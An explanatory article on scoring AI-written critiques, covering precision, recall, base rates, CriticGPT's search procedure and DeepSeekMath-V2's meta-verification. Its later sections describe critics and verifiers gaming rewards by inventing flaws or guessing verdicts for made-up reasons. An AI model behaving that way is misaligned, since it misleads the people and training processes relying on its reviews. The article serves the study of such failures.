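# Precision, recall and hallucinated flaws in model-written critiques

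## How critiques are scored for real, trivial and invented flaws

A critique points out problems in a piece of work. Language models write critiques of computer code, mathematical proofs, research papers and the answers of other language models. A model trained or prompted to do this is called a critic. Some critiques go to people, such as a programmer about to accept a code change. Others are used to compute a score for training another model. A critique usually contains several separate claims, each alleging one problem.

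Critics miss problems, and they also report problems that are trivial or don't exist. The two errors are linked, because the easiest way to miss fewer problems is to report more. A few statistical measures can show how bad each error is, and whether a new method has reduced both or only reduced one by increasing the other. Researchers don't always apply these measures to critiques in the same way, so the definitions need some care.

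### One function and three claims about it

Suppose someone asks for a Python function that averages a list of ratings. It should skip missing ratings, which Python represents as `None`, and it should return 0 for an empty list. A model writes this:

```python
def average(ratings):
    total = 0
    for r in ratings:
        total += r
    return total / len(ratings)
```

A critic responds with three claims:

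- An empty list crashes the function, because it divides by zero.
- The variable name `r` is not descriptive.
- The division drops the fraction, so ratings of 4 and 5 average to 4.

The claim about the empty list identifies a real flaw. The claim about the name is a nitpick, true but too trivial to be worth mentioning. The claim about the fraction is a hallucinated (or invented) flaw. Python 2 did drop the fraction when dividing whole numbers, but Python 3 doesn't, and a reader who learned Python long ago might well believe the claim. The critic also missed that the function crashes at the addition when the list contains a `None`.

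Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same division in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*. One component of their system proposes errors in a mathematical solution, and another labels each proposal as not real, minor or substantial. A substantial error invalidates the solution. They note that the distinction between minor and substantial depends on the task. An error that is acceptable in a proof sketch could cause a severe accident in production.

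If a text has two real flaws, a critique might report one of them, add a nitpick that is true but trivial, and invent a third flaw. Precision is the share of the critique's claims that are correct. It is 2 out of 3, or 67%, if the nitpick counts as correct, but 33% if only claims worth reading count, so a precision figure is hard to interpret without knowing how nitpicks were scored. Recall is the share of the real flaws that the critique reports, here 1 out of 2. Measuring recall requires a complete list of the real flaws, which nobody has for something like a research paper.

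The false-alarm rate is the share of sound pieces of work in which the critic reports a flaw, so measuring it requires testing the critic on sound work. The rate has no obvious counterpart for single claims, because computing one would require counting every flaw the critic could have invented but didn't, and there is no limit to how many there are.

For ranking critics a single number is convenient, and the usual choice is the F-score, the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R:

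F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values. A critic can't earn a good F1 by listing every conceivable complaint, or by making one safe claim and stopping there. In the example F1 is 0.57. A weighted version treats recall as β times as important as precision:

Fβ = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

The example critic scores 0.53 with β = 2, which favours recall, and 0.63 with β = 0.5, which favours precision. A security team worried about missing a hole might prefer F2, while a volunteer with too many bug reports to check might prefer F0.5. Anyone who reports a plain F1 has, by default, chosen to weight precision and recall equally.

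The choice of score matters more when the score is used for training. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared several ways of scoring a model's critique against one written by a person. On only 49 examples, recall agreed best with labels of whether the critique was correct. They still trained on an F1 score, partly because rewarding recall tends to cause reward hacking, where a model raises its score without doing the task better.

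### Claims, critiques and verdicts

All of these measures require choosing what to count. *The Critique of Critique* (2024) breaks a critique into small statements and has a language model check each one. Precision is the share of those statements that are factual, and recall is the share of statements in a reference critique that the new critique also covers. *CriticBench* (2024) scores a model's verdicts on whether answers are right or wrong and ignores the reasons it gives. Precision is then the share of the answers the model called wrong that really were wrong.

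A critique can also be scored as a whole. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) asked human raters whether a critique contained any invented bugs or nitpicks, and separately how comprehensive it was, meaning whether it left out any clear and severe problem. They separated the ratings because it isn't obvious whether a critique that correctly describes a serious bug but adds a false claim is better than one that contains two minor quibbles and nothing false. A single grade would hide why a rater preferred one to the other.

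The same critic can score very differently depending on whether errors are counted per claim or per critique. If one claim in ten is invented, and each invention is independent of the others, precision per claim is 90%, but about 65% of ten-claim critiques contain at least one invented flaw.

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses another rule for scoring whole critiques. Language models write mathematics questions, answer one another's questions and critique one another's answers, while other models and sometimes people act as referees. A critique that identifies a real error wins even if it also makes a false claim, but one that raises only very minor issues loses. A critique also loses if it names the wrong problem in a flawed answer. The paper's example is a critic that calls a proof circular when the proof is actually missing a case.

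The averaging function shows how much these counts can differ. Suppose the critic ends each critique by concluding that the code is flawed.

| Critique contains | Claims correct | Free of invented flaws? | Names a real, non-trivial flaw? | Verdict right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three claims | 2 of 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Only the claim about the name | 1 of 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Only the claim about the fraction | 0 of 1 | No | No | Yes |

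A critic can get every verdict right without saying anything true about the code. Wang and colleagues found milder versions of this when they had models pick the better of two responses and explain the choice. Among the correct picks, 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's came with a flawed critique, as did 44% of those from a small model made for such comparisons. The same mismatch was very rare on mathematics problems, presumably because a guess between two responses is right half the time, while a guess among many possible answers is rarely right. The percentages may be somewhat too high, because a critique counted as flawed when it didn't match the human critique closely enough, so a good objection that the human had missed would count against the model.

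*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) scores the reason a judge gives for finding an error. The judges check answers that cite internet standards, and the error to find is a citation of a standard that a later one has replaced. A judge gets credit only if it names the cited document and gives the replacement as the reason. A judge that calls the same answer a content error gets no credit, because it has noticed that something is wrong but hasn't identified what.

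Shah and colleagues also ask the same question with a date before the replacement existed, which makes the same citation correct. In a pilot, one open model with 32 billion parameters flagged almost every old citation whatever the date, so it would have scored very well if tested only on flawed answers. For correct answers, they keep two false-alarm counts, one for mistaken findings that a document was replaced or not yet published, and one for any finding at all, including complaints about relevance or content. Some organisations count any warning after which the developer took no positive action as an "effective false positive", whether or not the warning was correct.

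### Which outcome counts as positive

CriticBench counts a flaw as the positive outcome, the natural parallel to a medical test, where a positive means that the disease seems to be present. Much of the research on model judges instead counts a correct answer as the positive outcome. In *SLMJury* (2026), for example, a false positive is an incorrect solution that the judge accepted. The paper reports that false positives make up roughly 60–65% of the errors of its three best judges, which means that these judges tend to be too lenient. A reader who assumed that a positive meant a flaw would conclude that they were too strict.

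*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses "false negative" for a fabricated objection to a correct answer. Nie and colleagues use it for a valid solution that their system rejected. Precision and recall change meaning with the labels, so a judge's "precision" can be the share of accepted answers that were correct. From here on, "false positive" always means a false alarm, and figures from papers that use the reverse labels are converted to match.

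### How the share of flawed work changes precision

Suppose a critic is scored on its verdicts for 1,000 answers, and it flags 80% of the flawed answers and 20% of the sound ones. If 100 of the answers are flawed, the critic raises 80 true alarms and 180 false ones (20% of the 900 sound answers), so its precision is 80 out of 260, or 31%. If 500 are flawed, the same critic raises 400 true alarms and 100 false ones, so its precision is 80%. Its F1 rises from 0.44 in the first case to 0.80 in the second.

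Nothing about the critic has changed. The base rate, the share of the inspected work that really is flawed, has gone from 10% to 50%. A test set in which half the answers are flawed therefore flatters any critic that will go on to inspect mostly sound work. Recall and the false-alarm rate don't have this problem, at least not as a matter of arithmetic, since each looks only at the flawed or only at the sound answers. (They can still shift if the rare flaws are also the subtle ones.)

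The base rate can change during a single experiment. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) twice trained a model to write code, each time with a different judge model assigning the rewards. One judge had lower precision, but each had scored only the programs of the model it was training, and the two sets of programs differed in how often they were correct. Plesner and colleagues concluded that the comparison couldn't isolate the quality of the judges. As a model under review gets better, its flaws become rarer, and a critic's precision falls even though the critic's abilities stay the same.

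The answers that the critic lets through have a base-rate problem of their own, and Nie and colleagues have written it down as a cost. In difficult research most candidate solutions are wrong, and experts have to read everything that the critic passes. If s is the share of sound answers, R the recall and A the false-alarm rate, the number of answers an expert reads for each sound one that survives is

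1 + (1 − s)(1 − R) / (s(1 − A))

For the critic above, this comes to 1.03 when 900 of 1,000 answers are sound. When only 100 are sound, the critic passes 80 sound answers and 180 flawed ones, so the figure rises to 3.25.

### Moving the threshold and improving discrimination

Signal detection theory distinguishes a critic's threshold for raising an alarm from its discrimination, which is how well its scores separate flawed answers from sound ones. Suppose the critic gives every answer a suspicion score and raises an alarm when the score passes the threshold. Flawed answers score higher on average, but the two groups overlap, so lowering the threshold catches more flawed answers but also raises more false alarms. Each threshold setting is an operating point, a particular balance between missed flaws and false alarms. Moving the threshold doesn't change discrimination. When discrimination improves,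 both kinds of error can fall together.

The standard measure of discrimination is d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the averages of the two groups in standard deviations. If both groups follow bell curves of the same width, then

d′ = z(recall) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z turns a proportion into the number of standard deviations from the mean at which a bell curve has covered that proportion. The critic with 80% recall and 20% false alarms has a d′ of 1.68. On 1,000 answers of which 100 are flawed, the theory gives these results for it, and for a better critic:

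| Critic | Recall | False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d′ = 1.68, high threshold | 52% | 5% | 52 | 45 | 54% |
| d′ = 1.68, middle threshold | 80% | 20% | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| d′ = 1.68, low threshold | 95% | 48% | 95 | 432 | 18% |
| d′ = 2.49 | 80% | 5% | 80 | 45 | 64% |

Raising the threshold alone increases precision from 31% to 54%, but nearly half the flawed answers then go undetected. A report of fewer false alarms therefore doesn't mean much without the corresponding recall.

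AUROC, another measure of discrimination, is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen flawed answer scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

Most critics have no adjustable threshold, though many things have the same effect. For example, a prompt that asks for every possible problem lowers the bar. Nie and colleagues create a threshold by asking a model for its verdict many times and using the share of rejections as the score. In line with the theory, they note that choosing a cut-off only selects a point on the curve. Collecting more votes did help at first, because it made the score less noisy, but the benefit levelled off.

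Splitting the job into proposing errors and checking them helped more. When the same model judged whether one named error was real and substantial, instead of whether a whole solution was valid, its AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.90 on a set of research-level mathematics. The two scores measure different tasks, and some of the proposed errors may have been easy to dismiss, so the results for the complete system are better evidence. With false alarms on at most 5% of valid solutions, the system caught 70% of the flawed solutions on a set of competition problems, compared with 38% for voting. Extra training for the component that checks proposed errors raised the system's rate to 90%.

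That is better discrimination, since recall rose while the limit on false alarms stayed the same. The extra training didn't help everywhere; on another set, recall fell from about 85% to 83%. The comparison also doesn't address how to choose a threshold in practice, before one knows which solutions are valid.

### Claims that nobody can check in time

So far we have treated every claim as known to be correct or incorrect, but a reader with ten minutes may not be able to tell which it is. Suppose the critic had written that another part of the program might change the list of ratings while the loop is still running. That may well be true, but checking it would mean going through the rest of the program, which could take all afternoon.

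Marro and colleagues define a valid critique in a way that accounts for the reader's limits. They treat a critique as a claim plus a witness, which is a specific piece of evidence such as a counterexample, a failing test or a contradiction between two steps. A verifier, either a person or a model, examines the witness within a fixed budget and rules the critique upheld, rejected or unresolved. The critique is valid if the verifier upholds it. The verifier must be sound, meaning that it never upholds a bad witness, but it doesn't have to understand the whole answer.

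The claim about the empty list has an excellent witness, because anyone can run `average([])` and see it fail. The invented claim about the fraction is just as easy to disprove, because `average([4, 5])` returns 4.5. The claim about the changing list has no witness yet. Even if it's true, it isn't valid under this definition until the critic supplies one.

Validity in this sense is relative to the critics and the verification budget. A more patient verifier could uphold a critique that a hurried one left unresolved, and an answer that survives every critique could still fail with other critics or a larger budget. The definition also doesn't settle how unresolved claims should count towards precision. Marro and colleagues drop them, which is reasonable for ranking models, but a reader who has used the whole budget on an unresolved claim has lost more time than one who refuted an invented flaw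 with a single line of code.

In their experiment, critics declared 618 answers wrong. Panels of other models unanimously upheld 566 of these claims, and only 44 had to go to people. Even the weakest model, GPT-3.5, seemed able to check a claim. It answered about 16% of the questions correctly, yet its rulings on critiques agreed 95% of the time with those of GPT-5.4, which served as a stand-in for the truth. Agreement with a stronger model doesn't guarantee that a ruling is right, and a critique that was partly false still counted as upheld.

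The human referees, who all had a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science, needed longer. They ruled on 186 claims, including pilot work, and the labelling took about 90 hours. If both figures cover the same work, that is close to half an hour per claim. Mathematics also suits the approach because a wrong proof usually contains an identifiable faulty step. Marro and colleagues expect the approach to work less well where errors can't be pinpointed this way, as in subjective evaluation.

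## CriticGPT and the search that trades completeness against invented bugs

In June 2024, OpenAI published the first detailed measurement of how a critic trades missed bugs against invented ones. McAleese and colleagues trained the critic, CriticGPT, to find bugs in short Python programs written by ChatGPT. CriticGPT was a version of GPT-4, and models have improved so much since then that its absolute performance is mostly of historical interest. The link between the two kinds of error is still relevant, and so is a question the study left open, which is what balance between them helps human raters most.

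OpenAI trained ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and further training steers the model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. If the raters overlook a bug, the training rewards buggy code. OpenAI wanted critics that could show raters these bugs, though a critic could also mislead them with a bug that isn't there. OpenAI had already trained models to critique summaries in 2022, but CriticGPT critiqued answers to real ChatGPT requests and was itself trained with RLHF.

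### Inserted bugs, detected bugs and the rating form

McAleese and colleagues had no complete list of the flaws in each program, so they measured recall by checking whether a critique mentioned a particular bug they already knew about. They call this measure critique-bug inclusion.

For one test set, contractors edited a subtle bug into code that ChatGPT had written, then described the bug as if they had caught it while reviewing someone else's work. They also ran an existing critic on the altered code and checked that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers didn't enforce this rule strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find. The other test set used bugs that ChatGPT had produced by itself. An earlier rater had given each of these answers a low score and pointed out a clear problem.

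The inserted bugs aren't mistakes that a model would naturally make, and the detected bugs include only those that somebody has already caught. The inserted bugs were more severe on average than the detected ones and harder for people to spot. Both sets consist entirely of flawed code, so they can't be used to measure a false-alarm rate.

Contractors saw four critiques of the same program at once, without knowing who or what had written them. For each critique they answered these questions on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant "I'm unsure":

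- Did it point out the known bug?
- Did it miss any clear and severe problems?
- Does it have at least one nitpick?
- Does it have at least one fake problem?

The raters also scored how concise each critique was and how good it was compared with the other three. McAleese and colleagues relied mainly on comparisons between critiques of the same program, because raters were more consistent within a comparison than across the data set. For example, two raters may agree that one critique is more complete than another but disagree about whether it deserves a 3 or a 5.

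Contractors agreed with one another much more often about the known bug than about the other questions. They had a description of that bug and only had to check whether the critique mentioned it. To decide whether any other complaint is fake, a rater has to work out whether it is true, which can be difficult, as one published example shows. CriticGPT reviewed a short encryption program and warned that it imported its library under a name that could clash with an older, insecure library, and that it ignored the tag that would reveal whether somebody had altered the message. McAleese and colleagues note that at least one of these comments is a hallucinated bug, but they don't identify which.

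The study's evidence about missed bugs is therefore stronger than its evidence about invented ones. The disagreement also seems to have affected training. Critics trained only on ratings of unaltered code, where raters had no inserted bug to look for, did much worse on both test sets. GPT-4 stood in for the human raters in this experiment. The researchers suspect that inconsistent ratings led to a poor reward model.

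### What length does to the ratings

The question about fake problems applies to a whole critique, so longer critiques do worse on it even when their claims are just as accurate. If 10% of claims are fake, a critique with two claims has a 19% chance of containing at least one fake problem, and a critique with five has a 41% chance. The longer critique also has more chances to mention the known bug.

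In the ratings, critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch the known bug, and models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones, both inserted and detected. Critique length presumably explains some of this relationship.

Length may also explain part of the difference between models and people. The models' critiques contained nitpicks and invented bugs much more often than the contractors' did, although CriticGPT had substantially fewer than ChatGPT, which the researchers had only prompted to write critiques. But contractors who worked alone also made fewer comments. If a person makes two comments per critique and a model makes four, and 10% of each one's comments are fake, then 19% of the person's critiques and 34% of the model's will contain at least one fake comment. McAleese and colleagues report rates per critique, not per claim, so we can't tell how much of the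 gap would remain between critiques of equal length.

Both ChatGPT and CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each critique. The researchers attribute this mostly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries, and lastly to the difficulty of the bugs. On the detected bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to a contractor's 63% of the time, despite the invented bugs.

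RLHF by itself pushed CriticGPT towards precision. On the detected bugs, its critiques made fewer spurious claims than ChatGPT's, but they could also be less comprehensive. ChatGPT had received much more training data and compute, so the researchers also trained a version of ChatGPT on a budget closer to CriticGPT's. CriticGPT beat that version on both precision and recall, so its training had improved its ability to tell real problems from spurious ones, as well as raising its threshold for reporting them. It had also learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs, which probably made its critiques of natural bugs less complete.

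Asking a model for a critique also seemed to elicit more of its ability to find bugs than asking for a yes-or-no judgment. The researchers trained classifiers to judge whether somebody had tampered with code. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. The comparison isn't quite fair, since a critic can list several suspected bugs and get credit if any of them is right.

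### How Force Sampling Beam Search works

RLHF left CriticGPT at a single, rather cautious operating point. To get longer critiques without giving up too much precision, McAleese and colleagues added a search that runs each time the critic reviews an answer. They call it Force Sampling Beam Search. It makes use of the format of the critiques, in which every comment follows a highlight, a passage quoted from the code. The search has these steps:

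1. The software adds the symbols that open a quotation to an empty critique. This forces the critic to quote some part of the code and comment on it. The critic writes four alternative continuations, each of which may contain more than one comment.
2. The reward model scores the four critiques, and the search keeps the best two.
3. The software removes the end marker from both critiques, along with the last paragraph if it has no highlight. It then opens another quotation, so that the critic has to find something else to comment on. The critic writes four continuations of each critique.
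4. The search again keeps the best two and goes back to step 3, until it has completed four rounds.
5. The search picks a final critique from everything that the critic wrote in any round.

The opening round produces 4 critiques. Each of the three later rounds produces 4 continuations for each of 2 critiques, so the total is 4 × (2 × 3 + 1) = 28. The winner is the critique with the highest value of

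reward-model score + length modifier × number of highlights

The reward model predicts how contractors would rank a critique overall, and the contractors had instructions to favour critiques that were accurate, comprehensive, concise and free of nitpicks. The length modifier adds a fixed bonus for each highlight. Here is how the choice works with some made-up scores for three of the candidates:

| Candidate | Reward-model score | Total with modifier 0 | Total with modifier 0.2 | Total with modifier 0.6 |
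|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 highlights | 1.2 | **1.2** | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 4 highlights | 0.9 | 0.9 | **1.7** | 3.3 |
| 5 highlights | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.4 | **3.4** |

With no bonus, the search selects the shortest critique, which has two highlights. The critique with four highlights has a reward-model score 0.3 lower, or 0.15 per extra highlight, so the search ranks it above the two-highlight critique when the modifier is above 0.15. The critique with five highlights scores another 0.5 lower, perhaps because the reward model predicts that contractors would find a nitpick in it. The search therefore selects it only when the modifier is above 0.5.

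McAleese and colleagues tried four settings of the modifier, which gave CriticGPT's critiques an average of two, three, four and five highlights. They made the four-highlight setting the default. Varying the modifier let them trade comprehensiveness against spurious claims. Because the modifier affects only the final choice of critique, anyone running CriticGPT can change this balance without retraining it.

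### What the search can't do

A long critique still needs a decent score to win, and without that kind of filter, extra searching can be expensive. In *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026), language models reviewed 30 items, which included code and documents, and some set-ups added a second round of review. An independent second round raised recall from 0.53 to 0.62 but cut precision from 0.30 to 0.17. On average it found 0.43 new errors per item and added about 4.5 false alarms, so each new real error came with roughly ten false ones. (The paper's own summary gives a ratio of four or five, which looks like the number of extra false alarms per item.)

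Force Sampling Beam Search can filter out invented bugs only as well as the reward model can detect them. If contractors fail to recognise a convincing invented bug, they will rate the critique highly, and a reward model trained on their ratings will tend to do the same. Searching through 28 candidates can make this worse, because the highest-scoring critique may be one that the reward model overrates. The length bonus doesn't help, since a highlight adds the same amount to the score whether the bug is real or invented.

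The search can also only choose among critiques that the critic has written. With the same reward model, it made ChatGPT's critiques more comprehensive, but no setting gave high precision. Even for CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues describe the absolute rate of nitpicks and invented bugs as "still quite high".

Later work on a different filter shows how much a filter's results depend on the model that runs it. In *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review*, Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) automated CriticGPT's questions about nitpicks and fake problems by having a language model answer them on a 1–7 scale. Their system discards comments with low scores, and an optional "validator" rescores the rest. They tested it on code changes that had caused real failures and financial losses at a large video company. The known bug in each change corresponds to the known bug in OpenAI's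 test sets.

| Model | Known bugs found, no validator | Known bugs found, with validator | Bad comments, no validator | Bad comments, with validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 405B | 31% | 20% | 88% | 75% |
| Mistral Large 123B | 27% | 27% | 91% | 87% |
| Qwen2 72B | 40% | 27% | 91% | 91% |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 20% | 2% | 84% | 37% |

Here "bad" means irrelevant or wrong. The largest LLaMA model shows the familiar trade-off, as its validator removed some bad comments but also lost about a third of the bugs found. Mistral's validator slightly reduced the share of bad comments without losing any bugs, while Qwen's lost a third of the bugs and barely reduced the share of bad comments. Judging by the percentages, there were only 45 test cases, so the difference between 31% and 20% is five bugs.

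The smaller LLaMA model's 37% is less impressive than it looks because the system had almost stopped finding bugs. It had probably stopped commenting on many changes, and a change without comments seems to count as having no bad comments. In another configuration, the same model found none of the known bugs and still scored 47%.

### What people add to the critic

A person can also act as the filter. To test this, McAleese and colleagues gave contractors a review form that already contained CriticGPT's critique. The contractors often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often reworded them or added new ones.

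In one published example, a user asked for a function that opens a file only if it is inside the directory `/safedir`. ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path began with `/safedir`. This check would also accept files in similarly named directories, such as `/safedir_old`, and CriticGPT correctly pointed this out. But CriticGPT also complained that the function opened files only for reading, which it said could create "unintended vulnerabilities". McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that the critique overstates the severity of the other issues. A contractor could have kept the warning about the directory and deleted the rest.

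Teams of a contractor and CriticGPT wrote much more comprehensive critiques than contractors alone, though no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. Their critiques had fewer nitpicks and invented bugs than CriticGPT's but more than those of unaided contractors. Lowering the length modifier would also have reduced CriticGPT's spurious claims, but it would have made the critiques less comprehensive. The teams made fewer spurious claims than CriticGPT did at any equally comprehensive setting, so the contractors must have been able to recognise some bad comments that the reward model couldn't.

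Raters preferred the teams' critiques to those of unaided contractors 60% of the time, compared with 63% for CriticGPT alone, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. These figures don't show that removing spurious claims made the critiques better in the raters' eyes. Contractors also didn't catch every invented bug. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement of CriticGPT, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), that people sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing hallucinated problems, but it didn't give a rate.

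McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT, without the search, on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". Most of these answers weren't code. Whenever CriticGPT flagged a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor decided the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When contractors re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time.

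At those rates, a contractor would have to read about four flagged answers to find a bad one, compared with about 17 without a critic. The comparison may overstate CriticGPT's value as a reviewing aid, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, while the 6% seems to cover "flawless" answers in general. Some contractors may also have believed an invented problem. Still, the result is good evidence that a critic can direct people towards answers that deserve another look. The reward model helped too, since flagged answers whose critiques scored highly were more likely to have a real problem.

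In a competition programming experiment, critiques made no statistically significant difference to how accurately contractors picked the correct solution. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, with a model's critique of each. They had 20 minutes to choose and couldn't run the code. The critic was an early version without the search, and it had one attempt at each critique, whereas McAleese and colleagues had sampled ChatGPT many times to get a solution that passed. They suspect this imbalance explains the result. The experiment still matters because it was the only one in the study that used tests to check whether people with a critique reached the right verdict. Elsewhere, the researchers mostly assume that catching more problems leads to better labels.

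### Which balance helps the person reading

Force Sampling Beam Search made the balance adjustable, but McAleese and colleagues say they don't know which setting would most improve annotators' work. To find out, they would have had to collect a separate set of human ratings at each setting, train a model on each set and compare the models, which was too expensive. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) still called their choice of balance "an opinionated guess" in a post about OpenAI's later code reviewer, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*.

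The closest thing to a direct test predates CriticGPT and does not involve code. Xu, Lien and Höllerer (2023), in *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task*, studied 78 professional annotators who marked faces in videos so that software could blur them. A third worked without help, a third started from the suggestions of a high-precision system, and a third from those of a high-recall system. The two systems used the same face detector and were designed to have similar F1 scores. The annotators with the high-recall system finished sooner and missed fewer faces. When everyone later worked without suggestions, the researchers found signs that the high-precision system had harmed its users' skills.

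This result depends on how little work a false alarm creates. An annotator can recognise a false face at a glance and delete it from the whole video with two clicks, while adding a missing face may mean drawing a box and adjusting it in frame after frame. With code, the false alarm is often the slower error to deal with, because a comment takes a second to delete but can take a long time to check. Even in the face task, some false alarms were slow to handle, and annotators in pilot studies spent most of their time on a small fraction of the suggestions, such as tiny boxes and clusters of duplicates. A critic that makes a few very confusing claims might similarly waste more time than one that makes many obviously silly ones.

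Marking errors in translations is closer to writing critiques. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) gave professional translators German texts in which GPT-4 had already marked possible errors. GPT-4 tended to mark too much, which the researchers considered acceptable because removing a false mark is quicker than searching a whole translation for a missed error. The time per marked error fell from 71 to 31 seconds. However, the translators left about 1.6 marks per segment, versus 0.5 without help, so the time per segment fell only from 58 to 52 seconds.

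Either the unaided translators had overlooked most of the errors, or the translators given GPT-4's marks had left in many that they would never have made themselves. The aided translators weren't accepting everything blindly, though. They marked 71% of the errors that the researchers had planted and GPT-4's marks didn't cover, compared with 56% for the unaided translators. The experiment had no high-precision version, so it can't show that marking too much was the best choice.

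*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 29 developers reviewed small programs with planted problems. The developers worked without help, with a review by GPT-4, or with a review that described every planted problem and nothing else, which they thought a model had also written. Even this last review saved them no time, because they still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. With GPT-4's review, they reported more minor problems than developers without help, but no additional serious ones.

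The developers kept 89% of the problems that GPT-4 had raised and looked mostly at the parts of the code that its review had mentioned. People who check only the code that a critic mentions will probably overlook whatever it missed, which is a reason to favour recall. But if they also keep nearly every problem it raises, the invented ones will end up in the final review, and that is a reason to favour precision. Tufano and colleagues didn't compare a cautious version of GPT-4's review with an exhaustive one, so we can't tell from their experiment which habit does more harm.

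## DeepSeekMath-V2 and the rewards that teach critics to invent flaws

OpenAI trained CriticGPT on human ratings of whole critiques, which are slow to collect. A faster method is to have someone grade the work once and then reward the critic whenever its verdict matches that grade, so nobody has to read the critique. But a critic can reach the right verdict for made-up reasons, and the reward then makes it more likely to do so again.

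In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a proof verifier that had this problem, along with a way to reduce it. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes training a generator to write mathematical proofs in ordinary language and a verifier to criticise them, using the verifier's score as the generator's reward. With a great deal of computing, the finished system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90.

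### A reward that ignores the reasons

The verifier lists the problems it finds in a proof and then gives a score. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a proof with sound logic but minor errors or missing details gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error gets 0. To train it, Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. As long as the verifier used the right format, it earned

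reward = 1 − |predicted score − expert score|

Suppose a proof divides both sides of an equation by x − y without ruling out that x equals y, and the experts give it a 0. The verifier misses this error, wrongly reports that an induction later in the proof has no base case, and also gives the proof a 0. The verifier receives the full reward of 1, the same as if it had found the real error.

A verifier can often guess a proof's score without finding any flaws in it. For example, the model that wrote the first training proofs tended to produce short proofs with errors, so a very short proof of a hard theorem was probably bad.

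On a sound proof, the same false complaint lowers the reward, because a score of 0 earns nothing and a score of 0.5 earns half. The loophole is therefore confined to flawed proofs. It would hardly matter if people used only the score, but in DeepSeek's system the generator also revises its proofs in response to the analyses, so an invented flaw can lead it to change a step that was correct.

The formula also favours the middle score when the verifier is unsure. If it assigns a 40% chance to a proof deserving 1, 20% to 0.5 and 40% to 0, answering 0.5 earns 0.6 on average, while answering 0 or 1 earns 0.5. But a score of 0.5 has to come with a minor error, so the reward encourages a verifier that hasn't found one to make one up.

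### Meta-verification

Shao and colleagues added a second check, which they call meta-verification. It examines whether the flaws named in an analysis exist and whether they justify the score. Mathematicians first rated a set of the verifier's analyses by these rules:

- An analysis gets 0 if all the defects it names are wrong.
- It gets 0.5 if only some of them are wrong. It also gets 0.5 if the defects are real but the wording is inaccurate or the score doesn't fit them.
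- Otherwise it gets 1.

The researchers trained a meta-verifier to predict these ratings, then trained the verifier again with the reward

format × score reward × meta-verifier's rating

The meta-verifier doesn't look for errors that the analysis missed. If an analysis names no defects, the rules treat it as reasonable even when the proof is obviously wrong. This makes meta-verification much easier than verification, since the meta-verifier only has to examine specific claims, but it means that only the score reward penalizes an analysis for failing to report errors.

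The table gives the verifier's reward before and after the change, assuming that the meta-verifier makes no mistakes, that the verifier gives flawed proofs the right score unless it reports no problems, and that it gives a sound proof a score of 0.5 when it invents a flaw.

| Verifier's analysis | Proof with a fatal flaw | Proof with a minor error | Sound proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the real flaw | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | – |
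| Names the real flaw and an invented one | 1 → 0.5 | 1 → 0.5 | – |
| Names only an invented flaw | 1 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 0.5 → 0 |
| Reports no problems | 0 → 0 | 0.5 → 0.5 | 1 → 1 |

Inventing flaws no longer increases a critic's reward. However, on a proof with a minor error, a critique that reports no flaws now gets the same reward as one that finds the error and adds an invented one.

Meta-verification also changes when it pays to raise an alarm. Suppose the verifier thinks there is a probability q that a proof is fatally flawed, and that otherwise the proof is sound. It has one candidate flaw in mind, which has a probability r of being real if the proof is flawed. With the score reward alone, an alarm earns q on average and silence earns 1 − q, so the alarm pays whenever q is above 50%, however weak the candidate is. With meta-verification the alarm earns only qr, so it pays when

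q > 1 / (1 + r)

q has to be above 67% for a candidate flaw with a 50% chance of being real, and above 83% for one with a 20% chance. The threshold rises most for flaws that the verifier can't support. But if the verifier is certain that a proof is fatally flawed, it may as well guess, because reporting no flaw would also earn nothing.

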